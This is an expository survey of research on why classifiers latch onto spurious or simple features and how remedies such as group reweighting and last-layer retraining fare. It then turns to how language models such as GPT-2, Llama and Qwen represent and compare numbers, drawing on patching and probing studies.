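In this example, z matches the label in all the training data, but real shortcuts usually have exceptions, such as a photograph of a cow on sand. Suppose the training set also contains some pairs with z flipped, each in both orders, and the smallest gap among them is m. If m is at most 4k² + 1, the max-margin boundary misclassifies flipped test pairs only if their gap is below (m − 1)/2.

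A single flipped pair of consecutive integers has m = 1 and removes the reliance on z completely. One picked at random does much less, because its gap is typically about 30 and the classifier still gets flipped pairs wrong up to a gap of about 14. Ten random flipped pairs usually include one with a gap of about 4, which leaves errors only on consecutive integers.

Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020) call this a geometric skew in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*. They asked why classifiers use a spurious feature even when they don't need it. Earlier explanations assumed that the true feature was noisy or that the spurious one was simpler. To rule out both, they studied tasks in which a linear function of the true features separates the classes perfectly, while the spurious feature takes two values and usually, but not always, matches the label.

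Their explanation starts from the observation that fitting more examples takes larger weights, probably because a larger sample includes more hard cases. The minority group, where the spurious feature points the wrong way, is small, so the true features can fit it with small weights. The cheapest solution therefore uses the spurious feature for most of the majority and the true features for the exceptions. Let r be the length of the weight vector needed to fit the minority from the true features alone, divided by the length needed to fit everyone. If the spurious feature is ±1, its weight in the max-margin classifier satisfies, roughly,

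1 − 2√r ≤ weight ≤ 1/r − 1

As the minority shrinks, r approaches 0 and the weight rises to about 1, which is large enough for a flip to reverse the answer on the hardest examples. When r is close to 1, the weight must be close to 0. The bounds are loose in the comparison example, where r is 1/m. With m = 30, z contributes 0.94 of the required score of 1, and the lower and upper bounds are 0.63 and 29.

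Nagarajan and colleagues trained a linear classifier on a table of health records to separate lower from higher levels of obesity. It classified every test record correctly and gave almost no weight to whether a person used public transport. They then selected 581 training records in which public transport use matched the label and 10 in which it did not. A max-margin classifier trained on this selection was 99.5% accurate on matching test records and 57.2% accurate on the others.

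Image networks failed in similar ways. When a coloured line matched the class in half of the CIFAR-10 training images, a network lost at least 10 percentage points of accuracy once the line no longer matched the class. In another test, nearly all the training photographs of cats and dogs had a blue tint and one in a thousand had a green tint. Accuracy on green-tinted photographs fell by at least 20 points. The blue channel minus the green channel predicted the label, even though the tint itself did not. This difference is a slightly dimmed copy of the original photograph when the tint is blue and a negative of it when the tint is green, so weights that use it make blue-tinted photographs easier to classify and green-tinted ones harder. The loss was smaller when a tenth of the training photographs were green-tinted.

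### What slow training leaves behind

Even if the max-margin boundary ignores the spurious feature, gradient descent may take a very long time to reach it. Nagarajan and colleagues call the cause a statistical skew. In their simplest example, the label is ±1, the true feature equals the label, and the spurious feature is also ±1 but matches the label in only a share p of the examples. The minority of examples, where the spurious feature and the label disagree, are as far from the true boundary as the majority, so there is no geometric skew and the max-margin classifier gives the spurious feature no weight.

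At the start of training all examples have the same influence, so the first step increases the true feature's weight u in proportion to 1 and the spurious feature's weight v in proportion to 2p − 1. For the exponential loss e^(−ts) and infinitely small steps, we can solve the rest exactly. The correct score is u + v for the majority and u − v for the minority, and after training time T

u + v = log(1 + 2pT)

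u − v = log(1 + 2(1 − p)T)

The weight v therefore keeps rising towards ½ log(p/(1 − p)). Its influence fades only because u keeps growing, roughly like log T. With p = 0.9, v is 17% of u at T = 1,000 and still 8% at T = 1,000,000. Nagarajan and colleagues proved that this influence declines at the same 1/log T rate in all their easy tasks without a geometric skew, and that it declines more slowly when the spurious correlation is stronger.

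In the example, these leftover weights don't change the answer if the spurious feature flips but stays the same size. At T = 1,000, however, a flipped feature about six times larger than in training would reverse the answer, so even a small leftover weight can cause errors when inputs grow beyond their training range.

To isolate this effect in networks, Nagarajan and colleagues took 30,000 handwritten digits and made two versions of each, one with a matching spurious feature and one with an opposing feature. They then added copies of the matching images until they outnumbered the opposing images ten to one. Copies do not change which boundary has the largest margin, but networks trained on the set with copies lost more accuracy when the feature changed than networks trained on the balanced set. An experiment with CIFAR-10 gave the same result, but even the network trained on balanced data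 was not fully robust, so the two skews do not fully explain the lack of robustness.

### When the reliable feature needs a bent boundary

In those tasks, a straight boundary could have used the true feature. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) examines what happens when only one feature allows a straight boundary.

Shah and colleagues built artificial data from two kinds of feature. A linear feature is between 0.1 and 1 for one class and between −1 and −0.1 for the other. The values of a k-slab feature fall into k separate bands that alternate between the classes, so a classifier needs k − 1 thresholds to use it. The main data set had one linear feature and 49 five-slab features, and each of the 50 determined the label on its own. They also rotated the data at random so that no feature lined up with a single coordinate.

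In one image dataset, each example is a handwritten digit above a photograph. One class always combines a zero with a car, and the other a one with a truck. A standard image network could reach 95.4% accuracy using only the photographs.

To find out which features a trained network used, researchers shuffled one set of features among the test examples, which removed that set's connection with the label. They then measured how well the network's scores still ranked one class above the other, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance.

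| Simple feature | Harder features | Ranking with simple feature shuffled | Ranking with harder features shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|
| One linear input | 5-slabs | 0.49–0.51 | 1.00 |
| One 5-slab | 7-slabs | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Handwritten digit | Photograph | 0.50–0.52 | 1.00 |

The networks' outputs depended only on the simplest feature, even when there were many more of the harder ones. A network with 2,000 hidden units used one linear input and ignored 249 slab inputs. When Shah and colleagues removed the linear input, the same kind of network learned the slabs and classified every test example correctly, so neither network size nor the amount of data had kept the first network from using them.

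Margin maximisation does not explain the result, because a boundary that used all 50 inputs would have had a much larger margin and been harder to cross with a small change to the input. The networks behaved more like those of Lyu and colleagues, which settled on a straight boundary after the researchers added three points that made a bent one better. Shah and colleagues also proved a version of this for networks with one hidden layer and data with a linear input, a three-slab input and random noise. After a fixed number of training steps, the weights on the linear input are about √d times as large as those on the slab input, where d is the number of inputs. The proof covers an early stage of training and does not rule out later changes.

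One experiment made the linear input less predictive than the others. It carried no information in 10% of examples, so a classifier that used only this input could be at most 95% accurate, while any one of the 49 seven-slab inputs still allowed 100%. Across six network sizes, with the best of 180 training settings for each, test accuracy was between 94.0% and 94.9%, and training accuracy was between 98.4% and 99.9%. The networks had therefore fitted many of the examples with an uninformative linear input individually, without learning the slabs.

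### Later evidence on ignored features

Other studies have confirmed the pattern. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, gave a general definition of simplicity bias and proved that it occurs in networks with one hidden layer. Their networks rely on a low-dimensional projection of the data, so they respond to only a few directions in the input space. *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (2026) reports a similar effect in images of textures, where networks used a few low-frequency components, which describe gradual changes across an image, even though the many high-frequency components predicted the label better. The networks learned the high-frequency components when the low-frequency ones were not useful in training.

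A network's hidden layers can contain information that its output does not use. Shah and colleagues' test measures only the output, so it does not show that harder features disappear altogether. When Vasudeva and colleagues refit the last layer of their Dominoes networks, the networks trained with Adam again did better on the worst group than those trained with SGD. The training method therefore partly determines how much of the harder feature the hidden layers preserve.

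Changes to training can also shift which feature a network uses. Shah and colleagues had tried three optimisers, including Adam, and four hidden-unit functions on the slab data, with no effect. *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025) instead optimised the hidden-unit function itself, for either the digits or the photographs in images like those Shah and colleagues used. Each learned function shifted the network towards the chosen half of the image, so gradient descent need not always favour the simpler feature. But this method requires knowing which feature is right, and the networks still came to rely mainly on the simple features after enough training.

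Training a network to use the harder features first only partly prevents it from relying on a simpler one later. Shah and colleagues trained a network on slabs alone, blended its weights with random ones, and continued training on data that also contained a linear input. If the slab-trained weights made up half the blend or less, the final network used only the linear input. Even with no random weights mixed in, the network began to use the linear input alongside the slabs.

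This is also relevant to large pretrained models, although the evidence for them is less direct. *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* (2025) extends measurements of simplicity bias, previously made mostly in small networks with few inputs, to CLIP, a family of models pretrained on images and their captions. It finds that models with a stronger simplicity bias favour low-frequency features. Experiments on the usual benchmarks for spurious features also start from pretrained networks. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (2025), for instance, uses a network pretrained on ImageNet for bird photographs and portraits, and BERT for text. These networks still need special methods to improve accuracy on their worst group, which suggests that pretraining alone does not solve the problem.

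### When a simple boundary protects

A preference for straight boundaries helps when the more complicated pattern in the training data is wrong. Suppose 1% of the labels in the original comparison task are wrong, and every mislabelled pair appears in both orders. No line separates the classes, but the line with the lowest logistic loss is still exactly the diagonal, because the data remain symmetric and the correct labels outweigh the wrong ones. A network that fitted every wrong label would need many bends near the diagonal. In a network with one hidden layer, each bend continues along a whole line, so it could also change answers far outside the training range.

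Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, describe when simplicity helps and when it hurts. They treat learning as finding the shortest description of the training labels. The total length in bits is

cost of describing the rule + N × (extra bits per example)

where N is the number of examples and the extra bits measure how much worse the rule predicts than the true probabilities do. A simple rule has a low fixed cost, so it wins when there are few examples. A better but more complicated rule wins once N is large enough to repay its higher fixed cost.

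For example, suppose a rule based on an image's colour takes 100 bits to describe and uses 0.3 bits per example more than necessary. A rule based on the object's shape takes 1,000 bits and uses 0.1 bits per example more than necessary. A third rule also identifies where each image came from; it takes 10,000 bits and uses no excess bits per example. The colour rule gives the shortest total description up to 4,500 examples, the shape rule between 4,500 and 90,000, and the third rule beyond that. Only the shape rule would still work on images from a new source. More data therefore first removes a shortcut and later introduces another, and a bias towards simplicity delays both changes.

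Marty and colleagues tested the theory on handwritten digits, where the task was to decide whether a digit was less or greater than 5. The simple shortcut was colour, and the complicated one was a watermark drawn from a bank of patterns specific to each source. A larger bank made the watermark harder to learn. They report that the networks moved between features in the order the theory predicts. The images were partly artificial, so the researchers could control how hard each feature was to learn. In ordinary data, nobody knows the useful range of N in advance.

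### Balancing the groups

The two skews need different remedies. Showing the minority examples more often removes a statistical skew, because both groups then influence the weights equally. Weight decay, which shrinks all the weights a little at each step, also helps because training then approaches the max-margin boundary much faster. Neither method changes the max-margin boundary, so a geometric skew remains.

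Discarding majority examples can reduce a geometric skew. If the smallest gap is a in the majority and m in the minority, the comparison classifier misclassifies flipped pairs with gaps up to (m − a)/2. Cutting the majority to the size of the minority usually makes a and m similar, but it discards the close pairs that locate the boundary most precisely.

Nagarajan and colleagues propose keeping all the data and multiplying the margins of the minority examples by a small constant c, which makes those examples count as harder. In the comparison example with m = 30, setting c to 1/30 restores the diagonal exactly. A smaller c overcorrects and gives z a negative weight, so c needs tuning.

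Most of these methods require someone to label the groups. *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence* (2026) avoids this by using a trained network to detect likely minority examples, then giving them more weight in a second round of training. On the Waterbirds photographs, worst-group accuracy rose from 57.3% to 80.8%, while accuracy on the majority groups fell by one or two points. The method flagged about twice as many examples as it should have, but giving ordinary examples extra weight does little harm. The result comes from one data set and one training run, without a matched comparison against other methods.

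Even correct group labels can leave out some causes of a network's errors. *Avoiding Spurious Correlations* interprets several existing methods as fixes for the two skews, and finds that the group labels in standard benchmarks do not capture all the spurious correlations in the images. *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (2022) shows that a network can do worse on one group because that group's examples are more complex for it, even when the groups are balanced and there is no obvious shortcut.

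### Refitting the last layer and training for variety

Refitting the last layer takes much less compute than retraining the network. It keeps the hidden layers fixed and fits a new weighted sum of their outputs, usually on data with balanced groups or classes. If a hidden layer contains both x − y and z, a few flipped pairs of consecutive integers are enough to remove z from the new score. If every hidden unit responds only to z, no last-layer weights can recover the comparison of x with y.

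Training for variety aims to put more features into the hidden layers. Combining independently trained networks is not enough if they all make the same mistake. Shah and colleagues tested this on slab data in which the linear input was uninformative half the time. Like single networks, combinations of three, five and ten were about 75% accurate, because every network used the linear input and failed on the same examples. Adversarial training made their digit-and-photograph networks much more resistant to small changes in the image, but the networks still ignored the photographs.

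*From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (Yunis, 2026) reports more success with these images. Yunis trained networks in successive rounds with projected gradient descent, which restricts where the weights can move. The middle layers of networks from later rounds contained substantially more information about the photographs. But on a harder test with unfamiliar images, combining these networks worked no better than combining ordinary ones. A second method, which trained networks to differ in which images they represented as similar, did improve the results. Yunis then tried this method and three others on language models, and none clearly improved on independently trained models.

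Gains on broader image benchmarks have also been modest. DomainBed tests networks on several collections of images whose style or source differs from the training data. Dr Praneet's slides *Mitigating SB in Deep Learning* give an accuracy of 63.3% for standard training and 66.8% for the previous best method. His team reached 68.4% by combining two newer methods, one that encourages a network to preserve more features and one that encourages it to learn from a more robust network.

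## How language models compare numbers

So far, the network in the comparison task has received x and y as two quantities, and a straight line separates the two answers. Language models receive numbers as text, often one digit at a time. The task is still linearly separable with digits as inputs, but the training data may not determine the whole boundary.

### Quantities and digits

Write each number as a hundreds digit h, a tens digit t and a units digit u. The difference between the numbers is a weighted sum of these six inputs:

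x − y = 100(h₁ − h₂) + 10(t₁ − t₂) + (u₁ − u₂)

Suppose a linear classifier learns to tell which of two numbers, x and y, is larger from their digits, and trains on all pairs of different numbers from 0 to 99. Because the data contain every pair in both orders, the max-margin weights on y's digits are the negatives of those on x's. Let p be the weight on x's tens digit and q the weight on its units digit. The pair (11, 10) requires q ≥ 1, and the pair (20, 19) requires p − 9q ≥ 1. The smallest weights that satisfy both are q = 1 and p = 10, so the score equals x − y for every training pair. The margin is about 0.07, ten times smaller than when the inputs are the quantities themselves, and each additional digit would make it about ten times smaller.

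The hundreds digit is zero in every training pair. The gradient for a weight is proportional to its input, so training never changes the hundreds weight. With weights of 10 and 1 on the other digits, the hundreds weight would have to exceed 99 to classify all three-digit pairs correctly. If it starts at zero, the classifier compares only the last two digits.

| Pair | True difference | Score | Answer |
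|---|---|---|---|
| (345, 312) | 33 | 33 | Right |
| (345, 346) | −1 | −1 | Right |
| (345, 78) | 267 | −33 | Wrong |
| (812, 399) | 413 | −87 | Wrong |

On random pairs from 0 to 999, this classifier is right about 55% of the time. It is right on the one pair in ten whose hundreds digits match, and on about half of the others by chance. On consecutive three-digit numbers it is right 99% of the time, because it fails only at steps such as 399 to 400. An error in the boundary's slope, by contrast, leaves most random pairs correctly classified but causes mistakes on pairs of nearly equal numbers.

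Training on numbers up to 199 would fix the error. The pair (100, 99) then forces the hundreds weight up to 100, and the classifier is correct for all numbers up to 999. But this works only if each digit is input as a number from 0 to 9. Many networks instead have a separate on–off input for each possible digit in each place. The input for a 7 in the hundreds place is then still untrained, so the max-margin classifier classifies 130 as greater than 745.

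### Marcus on untrained inputs

Marcus (1998), in *Rethinking Eliminative Connectionism*, gave an early form of this argument for networks whose inputs are on–off features. He defined the training space as all inputs each of whose feature values appeared somewhere in training. A new input can lie inside this space, as 111 does after training on 101 and 011. The number 345 would lie outside it if the hundreds digit was zero in every training example.

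In *Relations between Variables*, Marcus (2003) uses the example of copying a binary number. All the training numbers end in 0, and the test is 11111. People answer 11111. He reports that a network with one hidden layer, after similar training on four digits, generally answered 1110 when given 1111. The weights from the last input never changed, because that input was always 0. The weights into the last output depended only on that output's own errors, so the network learned to output 0 there whatever happened in the other three places.

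Training a network on an input does not by itself solve this. Marcus trained another network to invert all 16 four-digit binary inputs but to copy only those ending in 0. Although it had received many inputs with a 1 in the last place, it failed to copy 1111. He accepts that such answers are mathematically sound, since no copying example had a 1 in that place, but objects that people generalise differently.

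A linear network that receives the whole number as one quantity can only choose between rules such as f(x) = x and f(x) = 2x, so a few examples settle the rule for all numbers. The same restriction prevents it from learning an arbitrary table, such as the phone number of each person in a phone book. Marcus's broader claim concerns functions that give every input a different output, and comparison is not such a function, but his point about untrained input weights applies to comparison unchanged.

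The problem of untrained weights applies less directly to language models. A transformer splits text into tokens, which may be single digits, and uses the same weights at every position, so training on a digit in one place also trains weights that process it in another. The model still has to compute each digit's value from its place in the number, then compare the results for two numbers at different positions in the text.

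### Comparing years in GPT-2 and Llama

A transformer keeps a hidden vector for each token, and every layer adds to it. Attention heads carry information from earlier tokens to later ones, and layers of hidden units, called MLPs, process each token's vector separately. In *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023) traced a comparison through these parts of GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model.

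The researchers gave the model unfinished sentences about events such as a war that began in 1732. Each sentence broke off after 17, the first two digits of the end year, and they measured the probability the model assigned to each two-digit ending. On average, endings above the start year received 81.7 percentage points more probability in total than the rest. To find the components responsible, the researchers fed chosen components the results from the same sentence with the last two digits of the start year changed to 01. If a component contributes to the comparison, this change makes the model assign more probability to years that are too early.

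Seven attention heads and the last four MLPs performed most of the comparison. The heads carried the start year to the end of the sentence, and the MLPs raised the probability of later years. When only these parts received the true year, the model kept 89.5% of its original performance. It favoured years that were too early when only these parts received 01 instead.

The ten most important hidden units in one MLP together produced a rough version of "greater than", and adding more units sharpened it. No single unit performed the comparison. Each unit raises or lowers the scores of a fixed set of end years, and the start year changes the strength of this pattern but not its shape.

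The years also lay in order along a curve in GPT-2's hidden vectors, which suggests a number line, but Hanna and colleagues could not establish that the model used this order to compare years. Removing the directions that showed the order barely changed the answers. Removing all the year information that a linear method could extract from the heads' outputs lowered the 81.7 points only to 64.7.

GPT-2's mechanism for predicting later years was not a general way of comparing numbers. Given a sentence in which an event "ended in the year 17YY and started in the year 17", GPT-2 used the same parts as when the answer should be later, and still predicted later years. "How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?" describes the mechanism as something between memorisation and general mathematical ability.

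*The Geometry of Numerical Reasoning* (El-Shangiti, Hiraoka and colleagues, 2024) gives better evidence that a linear direction affects the answer. The researchers asked Llama 3 8B questions such as whether Cristiano was born before Messi. The prompt doesn't include the numbers, so the model must recall them. Five directions in the hidden vectors were enough to predict birth years, death years and latitudes, explaining more than 80% of the variation in each.

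They then moved the second person's hidden vector along the most important direction and counted how often the yes-or-no answer changed. For birth and death years, the answer changed far more often than it did after a move in a random direction. For latitude, the gap was small, and the model had answered only 56% of the questions correctly before the move. So latitudes could be read from the hidden vectors, but the model could barely compare them. The count includes every changed answer, whether or not the new value implied that change, and the study did not examine how the model compares the two values.

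### Two directions and a plane in Qwen

Hindupur, Orgad and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds*, traced number comparison through Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model with 28 layers. The prompt gives one example and then asks for the maximum of two numbers. The model receives numbers digit by digit, and it answered correctly for all 8,010 ordered pairs of different two-digit numbers.

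The researchers mainly use a patching test. In one case, the model processes the pair (99, 61) and then the pair (12, 61). During the second run, the researchers replace one part of the hidden vector with its value from the first run. If that part carries the size of the first number, the model should treat the first number as the larger one. With the patch, the model incorrectly answers 12. It does not answer 99, so the patched part determines which position the model treats as holding the maximum, and the model later takes the number from that position.

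The mechanism they describe has these steps:

1. By layer 13, the hidden vector at each number's last digit contains a component along a single direction that rises with the number, roughly like its logarithm.
2. In layer 14, one attention head copies the first number's component to the second number's position and turns it into a new direction there, nearly at right angles to the second number's.
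3. The two components add up, so that the sum lies in a plane with one axis for each number. A straight line in this plane separates the pairs in which the first number is larger from the rest.
4. Hidden units in layer 14 compare the numbers within limited ranges, and hidden units in layer 15 combine the results into one answer.

The representations of the numbers from 10 to 99 also form a curved line when plotted along other directions. But patching the single direction for the first number produced the predicted answer in 94% of 400 test cases. Replacing the entire hidden vector at that position produced it in only 7%, perhaps because this also replaces other information about the digits.

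The table gives the success rate for patches at the second number's position. The two runs differ in the first number in half the tests and in the second number in the other half.

| Part replaced | First number differs | Second number differs |
|---|---|---|
| First number's direction, in the attention head's output | 46% | 0% |
| Second number's direction | 0% | 79% |
| Both directions, as separate patches | 67.5% | 88.5% |
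| The whole plane, after the head has added its part | 81% | 94.8% |
| The entire hidden vector after layer 14 | 82.5% | 98.5% |
| One answer direction after layer 15 | 100% | 65.5% |

The plane has two of the hidden vector's 3,584 dimensions, yet patching it worked nearly as well as patching the entire vector. When the researchers moved the vector to different points of the plane, the model's answers changed along lines roughly parallel to the boundary. They found the direction in the last row using cases in which the first number differs. It worked in only about two thirds of the other cases, so it may not capture the whole answer.

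### A separating line that the model does not apply directly

The classes are already separable in the plane, so earlier layers don't need to do any folding. A single hidden unit with the right weights could compare the numbers, but Qwen uses many. Hindupur and colleagues selected 12 of the 37,888 hidden units in layers 14 and 15, six in each layer, that mattered most whichever number they changed. When they patched the plane but held these units at their old values, the patch lost much of its effect.

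The six units in layer 14 respond to parts of the plane of number pairs. Some are active when one of the numbers, or the gap between them, lies in a certain range, and others compare the two numbers within such a range. Each hidden unit in Qwen passes one weighted sum through a smooth gate and multiplies the result by a second weighted sum, which lets the unit respond mainly in one area. The units in layer 15 use these local results to produce one sign when the second number is larger and the opposite sign when it is smaller, across the range of two-digit numbers.

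A representation can be linearly separable even though the network does not compute its answer with one hyperplane. The difference matters most outside the training range. For example, a network might have local units that cover the numbers from 0 to 99 and switch off beyond that. A linear probe fitted to its hidden vectors might find the exact diagonal, and might even classify 10,000 and 10,001 correctly. But the network itself would have no active unit for that pair, and its accuracy there would depend on its units, not on the probe's line. It is unknown whether Qwen's units behave like this for large numbers, because Hindupur and colleagues traced the comparison only for two-digit numbers. They used three-digit numbers only to check how the model represents each number.

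Their patching tests also leave out difficult pairs. The numbers in each test differ by at least 10 and always begin with different digits, so that the model's first output token shows which number it chose. The tens digits are therefore enough to decide every patched comparison, and a mechanism that ignored the units digit could pass these tests. The model must use the units digit somewhere, because it scores perfectly on all two-digit pairs. The maps of individual units did include pairs with the same tens digit.

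Hindupur and colleagues also note that their tests show changing these directions is sufficient to change the answer, but the model may reach the same result in other ways. They found several directions by training them to make patches succeed, a method that can discover shortcuts the model does not normally use. They studied only one model and one operation, taking the maximum.

Hindupur and colleagues extended their analysis to three numbers. At each number after the first, the model computes whether that number is the largest so far. For 40, 70 and 55, the result is yes at 70 and no at 55, and the last yes marks the maximum. At the end of the prompt, an attention head attends to the position of the largest number. They suggest that the head may find this position by checking the results from last to first, but they leave that question open.

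### Probes and stated answers

The logarithmic scale has a consequence for close pairs. If the boundary in the plane is off by a constant c, the model answers "first is larger" when log x > log y + c, or

x > e^c × y

An offset error of c in the logarithms is therefore a slope error in the original numbers. With c = 0.01, the slope is off by about 1%, so the model would confuse consecutive integers above about 100.

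Other studies find the same scale. *Language Models Encode the Value of Numbers Linearly* (2024) fitted linear probes to the hidden vectors of LLaMA-2 and Mistral models, and trained them to predict each number's logarithm because fitting the raw values over a wide range could give large errors. *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say* (Yuchi, Du and Eisner, 2026) used similar probes to measure what happens when two numbers are nearly equal.

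One study tested seven open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on questions in mixed notation, such as whether 5.7 × 10² or 580 is larger. The numbers had two to nine digits. In Mistral-7B, a linear probe recovered the numbers with a median error of 2.3%.

Comparing two such estimates works only if the numbers are far enough apart. Across the models, accuracy began to fall when the larger number was less than twice the smaller, and it was no better than chance when the ratio was below about 1.15. Mistral's median error of 2.3% suggests that accuracy should hold at smaller ratios than this, so the probes were probably noisier on other models or on the decimal numbers used in this test.

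A second kind of probe predicts which number is larger directly from the hidden vector at the end of the question. It was also less accurate for close pairs, but in four of the seven models it was much more accurate than comparing two estimated magnitudes. Those models had therefore probably compared the numbers by the end of the question, using more precise information than the magnitude probe could extract.

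The models often failed to give the answer that the probe found. The table shows each model's accuracy on the same kind of question after it saw one worked example (first column) and after the researchers finetuned it on 8,000 such questions (last column).

| Model | Stated answer, one example | Probe | Stated answer after finetuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 50.0% | 96.4% | 95.7% |
| Llama-2-7B | 50.8% | 98.4% | 94.4% |
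| OLMo-2-7B | 53.4% | 93.5% | 87.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 55.1% | 94.8% | 96.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 57.8% | 95.6% | 86.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 64.2% | 97.4% | 84.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 70.0% | 98.9% | 96.2% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 92.1% | – | – |
| GPT-4.1 | 94.2% | – | – |

The gap between the first two columns averages 39 percentage points, but the comparison favours the probe, which learned from 8,000 labelled questions in a fixed format, while the model was given one example. Some of the failures also had little to do with numbers, as Llama-2 always chose whichever position had held the correct answer in the example. Finetuning the models on the same 8,000 questions reduced the average gap to about 5 points.

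Finetuning worked slightly better when it also rewarded hidden vectors from which a linear probe could read the result of the comparison. Average accuracy rose from 91.6% to 94.8%, although Llama-3.1 did slightly worse. This suggests that making the result easier to read from the hidden vectors helps the model answer. But Yuchi and colleagues did not alter the hidden vectors of a running model, so they cannot tell which parts of those vectors it uses.

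### Probes on larger numbers and unfamiliar text

A probe can fail outside its training range for the same reasons as any other classifier. The clearest tests of this used older language systems. In *Do NLP Models Know Numbers?*, Wallace, Wang and colleagues (2019) trained probes to recover numbers between −500 and 500 from the vectors that represented them. The probes were accurate on unseen numbers within that range but failed on larger numbers, up to 2,000. On these larger numbers, predictions from word2vec vectors fell almost steadily as the true number rose, while predictions from BERT vectors mostly stayed near the largest training value.

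Wallace and colleagues also tested comparison. The probe, a small separate network, received five numbers of similar size and had to pick the largest, so random guessing would be right 20% of the time. The first column below shows results for unseen numbers within the training range of 0 to 99. For the other columns, the probe was trained on numbers from 0 to 150.

| Source of the number vectors | 0–99 | 151–160 | 151–180 | 151–200 |
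|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe, one vector per word | 90% | 19% | 17% | 21% |
| BERT, built from pieces of words | 95% | 35% | 11% | 14% |
| ELMo, built from characters | 98% | 65% | 57% | 38% |
| Character network trained with the probe | 98% | 88% | 84% | 82% |

Processing numbers as characters helps here because every digit in the numbers from 151 to 199 had already appeared in the same place in some training number. For a character network, these numbers therefore lie inside Marcus's training space. GloVe has a separate vector for each number, so it can't reuse digits this way. The character network still lost accuracy because those combinations of digits weren't in its training data.

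The probe also made errors when it received each number's value directly, as a logarithm. Its accuracy was 99% for numbers up to 99, 88% up to 999 and 68% up to 9,999, even though it was trained and tested on the same range each time. Wallace and colleagues found this surprising. Accuracy may have fallen partly because the lists became harder. The typical spread within a list was about 1, 3 and 10 for the three ranges, so the numbers in the largest range were much closer together relative to their size.

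Newer studies test changes of format and context more than changes of size. Yuchi and colleagues fitted and tested their main probes on numbers of the same lengths. When they fitted a magnitude probe to ordinary decimals and applied it to scientific notation, the share of variation it explained fell from nearly 100% to 56%, and in the other direction it fell to 34%. One probe fitted to both notations handled both, so a common direction exists, but fitting a probe to one notation does not find it. Even a probe fitted to numbers in scientific papers had a median error of 19% on such numbers.

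*Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* (Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues, 2025) found a similar dependence on context. Its probes use waves of different lengths because language models represent numbers partly through repeating patterns. In most layers of six models, these probes identified unseen numbers between 0 and 999 with more than 80% accuracy, usually more than 90%. In tests on Llama 3.2 1B, probes fitted to artificial arithmetic text transferred poorly to natural sentences, but probes fitted to natural sentences worked on both. The probes choose among the integers from 0 to 999, so they cannot output a larger number unless they recover its parts separately.

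### Larger models and longer numbers

Researchers can inspect the hidden vectors of the small open models in these studies, but much stronger models exist. The larger GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini were right more than 92% of the time on mixed notation with one example. They made mistakes at all ratios, but most often on close pairs. When the numbers differed by less than about 7%, the two GPT models were right only 75% to 85% of the time even with several examples, and the small models were close to chance. Longer numbers generally lowered the accuracy of stated answers too, while the probes on the open models stayed accurate.

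A number's written digits can also affect how a model judges its size. In *What is a Number, That a Large Language Model May Know It?*, Marjieh, Veselovsky and colleagues (2025) asked six models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to rate the similarity of all pairs of integers from 0 to 999. Distance on a logarithmic scale alone explained about 61% of the variation in the ratings, and the number of digit changes needed to turn one integer into the other alone explained about 21%. Together they explained 73%. Telling the models that the inputs were integers reduced the influence of the digits but did not remove it.

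This influence can cause wrong decisions. When Marjieh and colleagues asked models which of two concentrations was closer to a target, the models sometimes chose the one whose digits were more similar to the target's. For example, 357 is closer to 331 than 231 is, but 231 differs from 331 in only one digit.

All these models date from 2025 or earlier, and GPT-4.1 answers without first writing out any reasoning, so the results are a poor guide to the strongest models of late 2026. A model that can write down intermediate steps also has an easier task, because it can convert the numbers to the same notation before comparing them. Yuchi and colleagues report that the models they tested could convert 5.7 × 10² to 570 and compared numbers in the same notation with 100% accuracy.

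A written procedure can compare whole numbers of any length without using weights like 100, 10 and 1. The number with more digits is larger. If the lengths match, the larger number is the one with the larger digit at the first position from the left where the two differ. For example, 10,000 and 10,001 differ only in the last digit, 0 against 1. Each step compares two small quantities, so no slope has to become more precise as the numbers grow, but the model must count and line up the digits correctly.
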